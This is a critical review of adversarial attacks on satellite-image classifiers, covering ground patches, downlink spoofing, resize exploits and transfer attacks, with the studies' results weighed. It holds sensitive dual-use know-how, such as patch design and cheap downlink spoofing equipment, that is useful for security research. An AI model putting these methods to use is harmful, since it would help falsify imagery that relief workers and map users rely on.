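Czaja and colleagues treated the ground as flat and left out steep viewing angles, arguing that an attacker has little reason to prepare for images that are hard to interpret anyway. That argument is weaker in emergencies, when relief workers cannot wait for a better image. According to Weir and colleagues, the first clear, high-resolution public image of San Juan after Hurricane Maria was taken at 51.9° from vertical. Both the classifier and a patch designed for vertical views might well fail on such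 an image.

The atmosphere mostly helps the defender. Light from the ground crosses all of it before reaching a satellite, so haze lowers the contrast of a pattern and cloud can hide it. The height of the sun changes its brightness and the shadows across it. An attacker can't choose the weather on the day of the image and has to design a pattern that works in many conditions. (Later researchers used simulated haze and cloud as the attack itself.)

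Changes on the ground between satellite passes also make the attack harder. A video camera records a scene many times a second, whereas a satellite may not return for several days or get another clear view for months. By then a green field may be bare soil. The attacker's pattern does not change with its surroundings, so it can stop working if it depends on their colours.

Those changes also cause the classifier to make many errors without any attacker, so a defender can't treat the passage of time purely as protection. The *WILDS* (2020) benchmark includes a version of the Functional Map of the World that separates the images by date. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. In the region where it did worst, a network trained on the older images labelled 32.3% of the newer ones correctly. A network also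 trained on images from the later period reached 48.6%.

The defender's clearest advantage against an attacker working on the ground is the size of the area in the image. An image from the IKONOS satellite can span 11.3 km with pixels less than a metre wide, so a square image that wide has more than 120 million pixels. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly, which an attacker can do by editing the image file, but doing it on the ground would mean repainting about 128 km². Czaja and colleagues call this implausible and expect a practical attacker to alter a few small areas instead.

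The last difference is that a physical attack is limited by the materials available. An attacker editing a file can give a pixel any value, but on the ground that value depends on how paint, cloth or soil reflects light. Paint may match the desired colour in the three bands of an ordinary camera. Matching leaves in hundreds of narrow bands is much harder, because green paint and green leaves reflect infrared light differently. Combining a camera with LiDAR adds another obstacle, since the attacker must produce a believable height as well as a believable colour. These obstacles help a defender only if the classifier uses the extra measurements. The classifier that Czaja and colleagues attacked used only red, green and blue.

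### One patch for many views

An attacker on the ground can cover only a small area, so Czaja and colleagues used an adversarial patch. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) had shown that a printed sticker on a table could make a classifier label the whole photograph "toaster". A patch replaces the pixels beneath it instead of slightly changing their values. Its colours can be as strong as the attacker likes, but its area is limited.

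To make the patch work in more than one image, they used expectation over transformation, the method that Athalye and colleagues had introduced. An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of the chosen label for one exact image. Expectation over transformation raises its average over many altered versions:

maximise E[ log P(ℓ | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original, x′ the attacker's version and ℓ the chosen label. The letter t stands for a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size or brightness, or added noise, and E is the average over such transformations. The second term penalises the visible difference d between the two versions, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

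In each round, the attacker applies a batch of random transformations to the current design, computes the gradient for each result, and uses the average gradient to change the design. If brightening a spot raises the chosen label's probability in some views and lowers it in others, the effects largely cancel and the spot hardly changes. The spot changes a lot if the effect is in the same direction in most views.

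Athalye and colleagues tested the method on real objects by 3D-printing a turtle with a computed colour pattern and photographing it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 of the photographs and "turtle" in two. It labelled a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso "espresso" in 59 of 100. They also found that a design generally needs a larger perturbation to survive a wider range of transformations, and each extra source of variation in a satellite image widens that range.

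Czaja and colleagues changed the method in one respect. They did not have a program that could simulate seasons and weather over a town, so they used real images of the same place from different dates. Their attack searches for the patch r that minimises

Σᵢ [ J(tᵢ(xᵢ) ⊕ tᵢ(r), ℓ) + λ · dᵢ ]

In this formula, xᵢ is the place as it was when image i was taken, and tᵢ is the process that turned it into an image. The symbol ⊕ means pasting the patch over the image, J is the classifier's loss for the chosen label, and dᵢ penalises a conspicuous patch.

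The patch is a flat square made of smaller single-colour squares, each 0.5 m wide. For each dated image, the program reads the ground sample distance and scales the patch to cover the right width of ground. It then pastes the patch into the centre, runs the classifier, and measures the loss for the chosen label. It adds up the losses from all the images and adjusts the patch's colours to reduce the total. Computing one patch took about ten minutes on a single graphics card.

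One part of the penalty favours colours close to those underneath, and the other favours lines that follow strong edges in the scene, such as the edge of a roof or a shadow. In one example the classifier labelled a place of worship "hospital", and Czaja and colleagues judged the patch reasonably subtle, although it didn't quite fit the shape of the building.

### Sixty-six places, four false labels

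The experiment needed places with many good images. Czaja and colleagues began with about 12,000 scenes and kept only images that the classifier labelled correctly and that had a camera angle below 30°, no more than 20% cloud cover, and the sun at least 60° above the horizon. Only 66 places had eight or more such images.

Before running the attack, the researchers chose four false labels, "crop field", "hospital", "office building" and "park", to include both urban and rural scenes. They ran the attack twice for each patch size, designing the patch on the first image of a place and then on the first four images.

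| Patch width | Images used for the design | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

Designing the patch on more images helped more than enlarging it. A 30 m patch designed on four images made the classifier output the chosen label more often than a 50 m patch designed on one image, although it covered 36% as much ground.

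Part of that gain may come from how Czaja and colleagues measured success. They counted it across the whole sequence of images, and their table doesn't separate the images used to design the patch from the others. In a sequence of eight images, a patch that always worked on the images it was designed for and never on any other would score 12.5% when designed on one image and 50% when designed on four, which is close to the reported pattern. The real patches surely didn't behave this neatly, but we can't tell from the figures how well a patch would work on a new date, which an attacker who laid one on the ground would need to know.

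The figures for any wrong label are also hard to interpret, because a 50 m square in the middle of a scene may hide the feature that identifies it, such as the circle on a helipad. Czaja and colleagues don't report results for a plain grey square of the same size, so some of the 67.3% may be due to covering alone. The figures for the chosen label are better evidence of a real attack, because a plain square would rarely make the classifier label a stadium as a hospital.

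Poor alignment between images made the attack less reliable. Two images of the same place in this dataset don't line up exactly, so a patch pasted into the centre of each lands on slightly different ground. In one case, a patch made the classifier label a helipad "office building", which was not the attack's target label. In a second, very similar image of the same helipad, the classifier gave the right answer despite the patch. A real sheet on the ground would stay in place relative to its surroundings, though its position within the image would still vary.

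The choice of scenes may also have made the attack harder. Czaja and colleagues took them from the dataset's validation images, but Christie and colleagues report that they trained CNN-I on both the training and the validation images. If the released classifier was the same one, it had already been trained on the scenes under attack. Networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on, so new scenes might have been easier to attack.

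A working system could also combine several images before choosing a label. Christie and colleagues added up CNN-I's probabilities over all the views of a place, which raised its average F1 from 0.62 for single views to 0.68. The attack's success rates alone don't show whether a patch that works in only half the views would fail against such a system or still produce the false label, which could happen if the network gives that label a very high probability in that half.

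### Why large scenes were harder to attack

The classifier shrinks or enlarges every scene to a square of 229 × 229 pixels, whatever its real size. A patch of fixed width therefore takes up less of the picture when the scene is larger. If w is the width of the patch and W the width of the scene, the patch fills a share of

(w / W)²

In a scene 150 m wide, a 50 m patch fills (50/150)², or about 11%, of the image. The patch is 76 pixels wide and contains about 5,800 pixels. In a scene 1 km wide, the same patch fills (50/1,000)², or 0.25%, of the image and is about 11 pixels wide, with about 130 pixels in total.

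The large scene's pixels also blur the pattern. Each is 4.4 m wide and averages the colours of about 76 of the patch's small squares, so most of the detail the attacker computed disappears. To fill 11% of the large scene, the patch would have to be 333 m wide and cover 11 hectares.

The results fit this calculation. Attacks succeeded more often when the patch covered more pixels, and they mostly failed on stadiums, shopping malls and amusement parks, which tend to need large scenes. Czaja and colleagues hypothesize that the number of pixels explains this pattern, but their data can't separate its effect from that of scene class, because large scenes also belong to different classes from small ones. A stadium, for example, may be hard to disguise at any size because of its distinctive shape.

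### Favourable conditions for the attacker

The experiment was a white-box attack. It also assumed that every colour in the computed pattern would appear in the image exactly as planned. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied between 3D prints and had to allow for this in their design. A sheet 50 m wide would also crease, fade and collect dirt. Pixels at the edge of a real patch would mix light from the patch with light from the ground beside it, but no pixel in the experiment did.

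The weather and light were favourable too. Requiring the sun to be at least 60° above the horizon excludes most winter images outside the tropics and every image taken north of about latitude 53°N. In Moscow, for example, the sun never rises above 58°. The results therefore apply to clear images taken from nearly overhead under a high sun.

An attacker might exceed 53% by using a larger patch, placing several around the scene, or finding a better position than the centre. Czaja and colleagues suggest some of these improvements, and they claim only that it "may be possible" to cause errors under certain assumptions. The study is good evidence that one fixed pattern can mislead a satellite-image classifier on several dates, but weak evidence about how often a real sheet on the ground would do so.

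### From the ground to the label

A patch on the ground is only one way to cause a wrong label. An image passes through seven stages between the ground and the label, and an attacker needs a different kind of access to interfere at each one.

An attacker who alters the scene itself needs control of the site but no access to any computer in the imaging system. The largest patch in the 2018 study covers 2,500 m², about a third of a football pitch, and it would have to stay in place until the satellite passed. Anyone who visited the site or looked closely at the image could see it. The attacker also needs a copy of the classifier, or a surrogate model similar enough to design the patch on.

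To attack through the atmosphere, an attacker would have to change the light between the ground and the satellite, for instance with smoke. This again requires no access to a computer, but the attacker would have to control a large volume of air when the image is taken, and haze is much harder to shape than paint.

Someone who controls the software on board a satellite can change an image before it reaches the ground. A team from the defence company Thales did this in 2023 on OPS-SAT, a small European Space Agency (ESA) satellite for testing new software. According to ESA, the team uploaded a program that looked harmless but contained a hidden weakness, then used the weakness to reach normally restricted parts of the system and replace an image from the camera. Thales says its team could also mask chosen areas in the satellite's images.

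That test shows the attack is possible on a satellite in orbit, but the team had unusual advantages. ESA had given them information about the satellite's inner workings and let them practise on an identical copy on the ground. OPS-SAT also exists to run software from outside teams, and ESA says none of its other satellites works that way. On most satellites, an attacker would first need to break into the control system or plant a component during manufacture. *Silent Subversion* (2026), which deals with a satellite's status data, notes that a planted component could send false data in the correct format. Checks on the radio signal wouldn't detect the false data, because the signal would come from the genuine satellite.

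Radar satellites are also open to outside interference, because they form images from radio waves. The head of the radar-imaging company Capella Space told Via Satellite (2024) that it had seen radio interference with its imaging data. Interference can spoil an image, but making a classifier assign a particular wrong label would take far more precise control of the signal.

Satellites send their images to receiving stations over a radio downlink, and some don't encrypt or sign the data. If an attacker near a station transmits a stronger signal than the satellite's, the station may decode the attacker's data instead. In *Firefly* (2023), Salkield, Köhler and colleagues studied NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites, whose infrared measurements are used in a worldwide map of forest fires. They showed that an attacker's data could add false fires to the map.

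The attacker must be near the station or have a highly directional antenna, and must imitate the satellite's coding exactly. The equipment includes a software-controlled radio, an amplifier and a device that raises the signal to the right frequency, which amateurs have built for about $100. Salkield and colleagues did not test a particular transmitter, so the practical difficulty is uncertain. Their list of unprotected satellites includes many weather satellites and, apparently, Landsat 7, 8 and 9. The list is only a sample, and it doesn't include the commercial satellites that supplied the Functional Map of the World.

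An attacker might also stop an image from arriving. *Infiltrating the Sky* (2024) describes how a customer of a satellite company could place urgent orders that take other images' place in the short periods when a satellite can reach a ground station. Because orbits are predictable, the customer can choose orders that delay a particular image, or keep it waiting until the satellite runs out of storage and loses it. The evidence comes from simulations with real orbits and images. This attack requires only an account with the right priority, but it can't change an image's label.

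Once an image is stored in an archive, an attacker with permission to change the file can alter every pixel. The standard digital attacks, including FGSM and PGD, assume this access or control of the file on its way to the user. Changing a file in a central archive could affect many users at once, since most download images rather than receive the satellite's signal themselves. A user could detect the change by comparing the file with an earlier copy.

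Before classification, a program usually crops and resizes the image. *Threat modelling geospatial machine learning systems*, from a 2021 study by the security company F-Secure, explains how an attacker can exploit the resizing. Some programs use only a few of the original pixels when they shrink an image. In F-Secure's example, the program shrinks a picture of a full car park from 2,048 × 1,294 pixels to 256 × 162. The attacker changes only the pixels that the program will use, so the car park looks half empty in the smaller version while the full-size picture still looks almost normal.

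If the program keeps one pixel from each block of 8 × 8, fewer than 2% of the pixels reach the classifier. The attacker must be able to change the full-size image and must know or guess the final size and the resizing method, but doesn't need to know anything about the network. F-Secure suggests a resizing method that averages all the pixels in each block, which greatly weakens the attack. Other processing steps can interfere with an attack by accident. For example, the satellite images in the 2018 study had gone through JPEG compression, which can remove faint changes made before it.

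**The model.** An attacker who can read a classifier's weights still has to get the altered image into the system by one of the earlier routes. In the 2018 study, the weights were already public because Christie and colleagues had published the trained classifier. An attacker who can change the weights has more power, because they could make the model mislabel unaltered images. F-Secure points out that many developers start with someone else's pretrained network, so an attacker may only need to persuade them to download a tampered one.

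## Measuring the weakness across networks and sensors, 2019 to 2023

The 2018 study attacked one classifier at 66 places, so the weakness could have been specific to that network or those images. From 2019 on, several groups ran standard attacks on many more networks and other kinds of images, including radar and hyperspectral data. These were digital attacks that could change every pixel of a stored file.

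### Two networks and three image sets

In *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) attacked two convolutional networks, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and the deeper ResNet50. They described their work as the first on the subject, although Czaja and colleagues had published on it a year earlier. They fine-tuned each network on UC Merced, on NWPU-RESISC45 and on CLRS, a set of 15,000 images in 25 classes. One classifier labelled an image "airplane" with 99.81% confidence and the altered version "beach" with 99.87%.

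The attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is projected gradient descent started from the original image. An attack counted as a success only if the network classified the original image correctly and the altered image incorrectly, giving its chosen label a probability above 0.7 each time.

| Images | Network | Test accuracy | FGSM success | BIM success |
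|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | InceptionV1 | 71.7% | 0% | 0.8% |
| UC Merced | ResNet50 | 78.5% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | InceptionV1 | 86.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | ResNet50 | 89.6% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| CLRS | InceptionV1 | 81.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| CLRS | ResNet50 | 84.2% | 16.1% | 16.1% |

(For InceptionV1 on NWPU-RESISC45 the paper prints success rates of 0.37% and 11.11%. These don't match its own counts of 28 and 94 successes among 25,200 images, so the table uses the counts.)

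InceptionV1 looks far more robust than ResNet50, and Chen and colleagues credit its filters of several sizes. Models trained on UC Merced seem the most vulnerable. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small number of images and classes, which they think leaves the boundaries between classes close to the images.

Both explanations are weak. The comparison of image sets relies on ResNet50 alone, because the attacks almost never worked on InceptionV1. CLRS has only four more classes than UC Merced, so the number of classes is unlikely to explain a drop from 86% to 16%. A likelier cause is the number of images per class, which is 600 in CLRS and 100 in UC Merced.

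The attacks may also have been weak. The paper gives neither the perturbation budget nor the number of steps, and BIM did no better than FGSM on ResNet50, although BIM recomputes the gradient at each step, which usually makes an attack much stronger. The 0.7 threshold would also make a less confident network look more robust than it was, because an attack that changed the label still counted as a failure if the network gave the new label a probability of, for example, 0.6.

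The UC Merced classifiers also generalised poorly. They labelled more than 99% of their training images correctly but fewer than 80% of the test images, whereas the fine-tuned GoogLeNet of 2015 had reached 97.1%. About four fifths of the attacked images came from the training set, which the networks had largely memorised.

### Forty-eight combinations

The same group's larger study, *An Empirical Study of Adversarial Examples on Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (2021), tested eight networks on six image sets with four attacks. Success rates were above 98% in all 48 combinations of network and image set. The low rates of 2019 therefore probably reflect the attacks more than the networks.

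The study used the FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks, according to a reader's notes on the Chinese site CSDN. The optical images came from AID, UC Merced, NWPU-RESISC45 and EuroSAT, which has 13 spectral bands. The radar images came from the Sentinel-1 satellite and from MSTAR, a collection showing vehicles such as tanks and bulldozers at 0.3 m resolution.

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner have no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation and can keep enlarging it until the attack works, so their success rate should be near 100% on almost any undefended network. The 98% figure is good evidence that no combination was immune, but it can't show which network was hardest to fool. The size of the perturbation, which the study recorded as an ℓ2 distance, is a better measure of that.

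The study reports that the problem is less serious for optical images that are richer in features, which agrees with the 2019 paper. But the reader's notes also quote a conclusion that seems to contradict this, that adversarial examples stay close to the original optical images because those images hold so much information. A classifier is easier to fool if a smaller change is enough. For radar, according to the notes, the correlation was positive in some cases and negative in others. Feature richness is therefore a doubtful guide to which classifiers are at risk.

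### Why the wrong labels cluster

Chen and colleagues found that an attack's wrong labels for a given class concentrate in a few other classes, a pattern they called attack selectivity. If the wrong labels were random, each of the 44 wrong classes in a 45-class network would receive about 2.3% of them. In 2019 they compressed the output of each network's last layer for every image into a simple map, on which images with similar outputs lie close together, and measured the distance from an image to the centre of each class. In the UC Merced examples they show, most of the wrong labels belonged to the five nearest classes.

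A linear classifier shows why this might happen. Suppose each class k has weights wₖ and a score zₖ, and the true class y has the highest score. The smallest maximum-norm budget that lets class k overtake class y is

εₖ = (z_y − zₖ) / ‖w_y − wₖ‖₁

The numerator is the gap between the two scores. The denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights, because the attacker pushes every pixel value in the direction that closes the gap.

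Suppose a hypothetical image scores 9 for farmland, 7 for meadow and 1 for harbour, and the denominators are 1,000 for meadow and 1,600 for harbour. Changing the label from farmland to meadow requires a budget of 2/1,000 = 0.002, and changing it to harbour requires 8/1,600 = 0.005. An attacker limited to 1/255, about 0.004, can therefore change the label to meadow but not to harbour.

Under the formula, a class whose weights are very different from all the others also has large denominators, so a small perturbation may be enough to move images into it from many classes that look nothing like it. Chen and colleagues noticed that most of the wrong labels in their 2019 experiment were "beach", a class that doesn't resemble airplanes, for example. *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022) reports a more extreme case, in which one fixed pattern was applied to all images.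 On the network VGG19, this pattern moved more than 88% of a validation set with 38 classes into just three, compared with the 8% or so that an even spread would have put there. Thirty-eight kinds of scene can't all resemble the same three, so similarity between scenes is at most part of the explanation.

Researchers also disagree about whether the clusters depend on the network. The 2021 study found that neither the network nor the attack affected them. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) found much the same on MSTAR, where networks under attack misclassified each type of vehicle mainly as two to five others. They usually misclassified the D7 bulldozer as a ZIL-131 truck, a ZSU-234 anti-aircraft gun or a T-62 tank, whichever attack or network the researchers used. The confusions were also roughly symmetric, and the paper attributes them partly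 to the vehicles themselves.

*Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) attacked UC Merced classifiers with simulated clouds and found that the clusters did depend on the network's structure. The difference could arise because a cloud changes an image far more than a faint perturbation does and may push it well past the nearest decision boundary. Whatever the reason, the claim that each class has a fixed set of wrong labels seems too strong for optical images.

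### Attacks made on one model and tried on another

Selectivity matters most for targeted attacks, where the attacker needs a particular label that may not be a nearby one. Xu, Du and Zhang (2021) tried targeted and untargeted attacks on scene classifiers. According to the review by Xu and colleagues, most leading networks gave wrong labels with very high confidence. Mei and colleagues add that people could not see the perturbations.

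Xu, Du and Zhang, who also ran an early test of adversarial training, then tried adversarial examples made on AlexNet against other models. Deeper networks lost accuracy to varying degrees but resisted better than shallow ones. Support vector machines (SVMs) were also less affected by examples made on deep networks. An SVM is an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between their training images, and engineers often paired it with hand-designed features such as SIFT.

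Xu and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show older classifiers to be robust, so it isn't a good reason to go back to them for safety. The result probably reflects how the adversarial examples were made. An attacker who uses AlexNet's gradient chooses every small change to exploit AlexNet's weaknesses. On an SVM that relies on different measurements, the same perturbation may have little more effect than random noise, which barely changed the score in the linear example.

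An attacker who knew the SVM would tailor the perturbation to it instead. A linear SVM applied directly to pixel values has much the same form as the linear digit classifier that FGSM defeated almost completely in 2014.

Hand-crafted features are harder to attack because some have no useful gradient, but they aren't necessarily stable. In a patch of water with perfectly uniform brightness, for instance, darkening one pixel by a single level changes the local binary patterns recorded around it. A fair test would attack the whole program, including the step that computes the features.

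The finding about depth calls for the same caution, since a deep network might resist adversarial examples generated using AlexNet because it is robust, or only because it differs from AlexNet. Chen and colleagues attacked each network directly in 2019 and found the deeper one much easier to fool, though their experiment had problems of its own. Researchers later designed attacks to transfer between models, as in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022).

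### Hyperspectral images

Hyperspectral classifiers usually label each pixel rather than the whole scene, using the pixel's spectrum and often its surroundings. In a 2021 experiment described in the review by Xu and colleagues, a network called PResNet had an overall accuracy of only 35.01% under a perturbation with a budget of 0.04. If the values run from 0 to 1, that budget is about ten brightness levels out of 256, slightly more than the 8/255 common in tests on photographs.

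Xu and colleagues consider attacks more serious for hyperspectral images than for other optical images because labelled training data are scarce and each pixel has many values. The linear example explains why the number of values matters. A patch of 9 × 9 pixels has 243 values in an ordinary colour image and 16,200 in a hyperspectral image with 200 bands. With weights of the same size, the worst-case shift in the score is about 67 times larger for the hyperspectral patch, whereas the shift from random noise is only about eight times larger.

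A real network with more inputs would probably have smaller weights, so the true difference is likely to be smaller too. The result also comes from one network and one image, whose file the attacker could edit freely. Neighbouring bands in a real spectrum tend to have similar values, while a computed perturbation can raise one band and lower the next. An attacker on the ground could hardly reproduce that pattern with only paint or cloth.

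### Radar images

In the 2021 study, adversarial examples made from synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) images fooled models at an average rate of 76.01%, apparently measured on models other than the ones used to make the examples. Xu and colleagues, too, report that radar examples carried over between models more readily than optical ones, and they conclude that radar classifiers are easier to attack. These findings conflict with the argument above, which implies that SAR images should be relatively safe because they have few bands.

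That conclusion holds for attacks that rely on transferability. It doesn't follow for white-box attacks, which succeeded more than 98% of the time on both optical and radar images. This distinction also removes most of the conflict with the hyperspectral result, because the number of bands affects how much an attacker can change one model's output, while transferability depends on how much two models have in common.

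It is less clear why radar models should have more in common. One explanation, suggested by the MSTAR results, is that the confusions between vehicles come largely from the vehicles and their radar echoes. Different networks would then learn similar boundaries, and a perturbation that crosses one boundary would often cross the others. MSTAR also has few classes, and its images may contain few distinct patterns for networks to learn. None of these studies separates the effect of radar from that of the particular datasets, so a larger and more varied set of radar scenes might give a different result.

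### Bad weather and deliberate attacks

By 2023 researchers had attacked many networks, but with different images, attack budgets and ways of counting. Mei and colleagues ran the same tests on 23 classifiers. Nineteen were convolutional networks, from small ones designed for phones to the 152-layer ResNet-152. The other four were transformers: two versions of the original vision transformer (ViT) and two of Swin, which compares image patches only within smaller windows. The team trained all 23 on half of AID's 10,000 images and tested them on the other half.

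To test natural robustness, they added seven kinds of disturbance to the images, each at five strengths. Four imitate faults in the sensor or the signal. Gaussian noise, for example, shifts every pixel value by a small random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. The other three simulate fog, rain and snow. These three suit drones better than satellites, because a satellite passing over a rainstorm mostly photographs the top of the cloud.

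The attacks were all white-box. They included FGSM at three strengths, MI-FGSM (a multi-step version with momentum), projected gradient descent (PGD), Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, a standard suite that runs several strong attacks and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 | Swin-T |
| Fog | Swin-T | ResNet-101 | WRN-101-2 |
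| Rain | Swin-T | Swin-S | ResNeXt-101 |
| Snow | Swin-T | Swin-S | ResNeXt-101 |
| Gaussian noise | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-152 | Swin-T |
| FGSM, weakest | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | Swin-S |
| FGSM, strongest | ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt-101 | ResNet-152 |
| PGD | ResNeXt-50 | ShuffleNetV2-x2.0 | DenseNet-121 |
| Carlini–Wagner | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ResNeXt-50 |
| AutoAttack | none | none | none |

Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell below 0.05%, which on 5,000 test images means at most two correct labels, so Mei and colleagues couldn't use it to rank the networks. The weaker attacks produced rankings, but these depended on the attack. ViT-B/16 came first under the weakest version of FGSM but was not among the top five under the two stronger versions or under PGD.

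The table gives only rankings, so the gaps between networks may be tiny. And since AutoAttack broke every network, a high rank under PGD may partly reflect how poorly a network's gradients guide that attack. Choosing ResNeXt-50 for a working system because of its first-place rankings would be risky.

Swin-T, the smaller of the two Swin transformers, shows how little the natural tests predict performance under attack. It ranked first in fog, rain, snow and salt-and-pepper noise, and was among the top five in six of the seven natural tests. Among the six attacks that allowed a ranking, it made the top five only once, placing fifth under the weakest FGSM attack. ShuffleNetV2-x2.0, by contrast, came second under PGD but was not in the top five for any natural disturbance.

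Random-noise tests measure how often a network fails under typical disturbances, whereas an attack searches for the most damaging one within a size limit. A classifier could therefore pass every realistic noise test and still fail under a change too small to see. Fog and rain are less random than sensor noise because they alter whole regions together, but like sensor noise, they aren't chosen using the network's gradient.

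Mei and colleagues also tested programs that find objects in overhead images, with a similar result. The detector YOLOv5 ranked first under six of the seven natural disturbances and second under the other, but it dropped out of the top five under two of the four adversarial patch attacks.

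## Attacks without access to the model, from 2022

As in most earlier studies, Mei and colleagues gave every attack the network's weights, which a real attacker rarely has. Yonghao Xu and Pedram Ghamisi raised this objection in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022) and tried to fool scene classifiers without any information about them.

Without the weights, an attacker can either query the model or work on a surrogate.

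### Queries and surrogates

A query attack estimates the gradient from outside. In its plainest form, the attacker sends an image, changes one pixel value by a small amount h, sends the image again and compares the two losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)] / h

Here eᵢ marks the single value that changes. For a 256 × 256 colour image, one full estimate takes 196,609 queries, and an attack of ten steps takes nearly two million. Faster methods don't compute the whole gradient. One of them picks a random direction, tests the image with that direction added and with it subtracted, and keeps whichever version lowers the model's confidence in the true label.

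All of these methods need a model that answers strangers. An online service might, although its operators could notice thousands of nearly identical images from one customer. A classifier running inside a defence ministry would not. (Later query attacks on scene classifiers used simulated clouds.)

A surrogate attack needs no answers at all. The attacker trains or downloads a network, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the finished image once. Whether this works depends on how much the surrogate and the victim have in common, which the linear example from the start of this history can show. Suppose both models are linear, with weights of average size m on n pixel values, and their weights have the same sign at a share p of those values. A perturbation computed on the surrogate then shifts the victim's score by

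ε · m · n · (2p − 1)

In that example the full shift was 7.7, which cut the probability of the correct class from 99% to about 4%. If the signs agree at only 60% of the values, the shift is a fifth as large and the probability falls only to about 95%. Quadrupling the budget then lowers it to about 17%. If the signs agree at half the values, the perturbation has no effect on average. An attacker who relies on transfer must therefore find a surrogate that resembles the victim or accept a more visible change.

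### Mixup-Attack and Mixcut-Attack

Xu, Du and Zhang had already found that adversarial examples made on AlexNet lost much of their effect on deeper networks. Ordinary attacks target a network's final scores, which depend on all of that network's peculiarities. The first layers of very different networks tend to respond similarly to edges, colours and textures, so Xu and Ghamisi attacked those layers of the surrogate instead.

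Their Mixup-Attack begins by taking one random training image from each of ten classes and averaging them, pixel by pixel, into a blend x̃ that belongs to no class in particular. The surrogate processes both the blend and the image under attack as far as its first pooling layer, an early stage that shrinks the image. The attacker then changes the image so that its early features come to resemble those of the blend, by maximising

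−Σ F(x) · log( F(x) / F(x̃) ) + β · CE(x, y)

F stands for the early features. The sum over all of them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of values is from another, and the minus sign means that the attack is designed to shrink it. CE is the cross-entropy loss for the true label y, and β sets its weight. The attack takes five steps and uses momentum, adding each new gradient to a running total, so directions that help at several steps have more influence than those that help only once.

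Mixcut-Attack differs only in the blend. Instead of averaging the ten images, it cuts one horizontal strip from each and stacks the strips.

Xu and Ghamisi trained all their networks on half of AID and attacked images from the other half. The table gives the share of images that each network mislabelled when the attacker used ResNet18 as the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet18 itself | DenseNet121 | Inception-v3 | AlexNet | RegNetX-16GF |
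|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.16% | 31.68% | 38.58% | 22.52% | 22.74% |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.98% | 75.92% | 56.40% | 47.80% | 60.48% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 70.50% | 54.90% | 45.72% | 55.72% |
| Mixup-Attack | 94.50% | 84.86% | 77.00% | 81.70% | 87.04% |
| Mixcut-Attack | 99.98% | 89.84% | 76.52% | 81.74% | 86.66% |

The older multi-step attacks already transferred quite well to DenseNet121, so the new ones improved on iterated FGSM by only 9 to 14 percentage points. They gained far more on AlexNet, where the success rate rose from 48% to 82%. These rates include images the network would have mislabelled anyway, but that inflates them only slightly. DenseNet121, for example, mislabelled 4.5% of the unaltered images.

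The choice of surrogate matters about as much as the method. Mixcut-Attack fooled DenseNet121 on 90% of images with ResNet18 as the surrogate, 67% with the small network RegNetX-400MF and 53% with AlexNet. With AlexNet, it did worse than iterated FGSM did with ResNet18.

To see what each part of Mixup-Attack contributes, Xu and Ghamisi added the parts one at a time and attacked Inception-v3 from ResNet18.

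| Parts used | AID | UC Merced |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss only | 56.40% | 31.71% |
| With early features | 64.54% | 64.57% |
| With early features and momentum | 77.00% | 70.86% |

On UC Merced, the early features account for 33 of the 39 points gained. On AID they add only 8 points, while momentum, an already established technique, adds more than 12. The test doesn't include momentum with the cross-entropy loss alone, so the paper's central idea may contribute less to the gain on AID than the full attack's results suggest.

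Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) built on the same principle in *Generating Adversarial Examples Against Remote Sensing Scene Classification via Feature Approximation*. They pulled an image's features towards those of an image designed to belong to no class, and used several surrogates at once. They report success rates more than 15% higher on average than those of earlier untargeted black-box attacks on UC Merced and AID. Zhuang and colleagues similarly argue that fog-shaped patterns transfer because many kinds of network respond to broad, smooth structures.

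### How visible the changes are

The perturbation limit used for these success rates is unclear because Xu and Ghamisi set both ε and the step size to 1 under the maximum norm but don't state the scale of the pixel values. Three readings are possible.

If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the image with any other. That can't be the intended scale, because the published altered images look much like the originals. If the values run from 0 to 255, each step changes a pixel by at most one brightness level, so five steps change it by at most five, or 2% of the range, which nobody would see. But programs usually rescale an image before a network receives it, by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. With the usual ImageNet figures, one unit on that scale is about 57 brightness levels, which would show as obvious noise.

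The printed examples suggest that the 0 to 255 reading is right. On that reading, a single FGSM step of one brightness level, computed on a different network, raised DenseNet121's error rate from 4.5% to 31.7%, which is a little hard to believe. The instructions in *UAE-RS*, the code and data released by IARAI, the institute where both researchers worked, don't give the unit either. Anyone could settle the question by subtracting the original images from the released adversarial ones. The experiment is good evidence that early features help an attack to transfer, but until someone makes that check, it is poor evidence that invisible changes are enough to fool a classifier.

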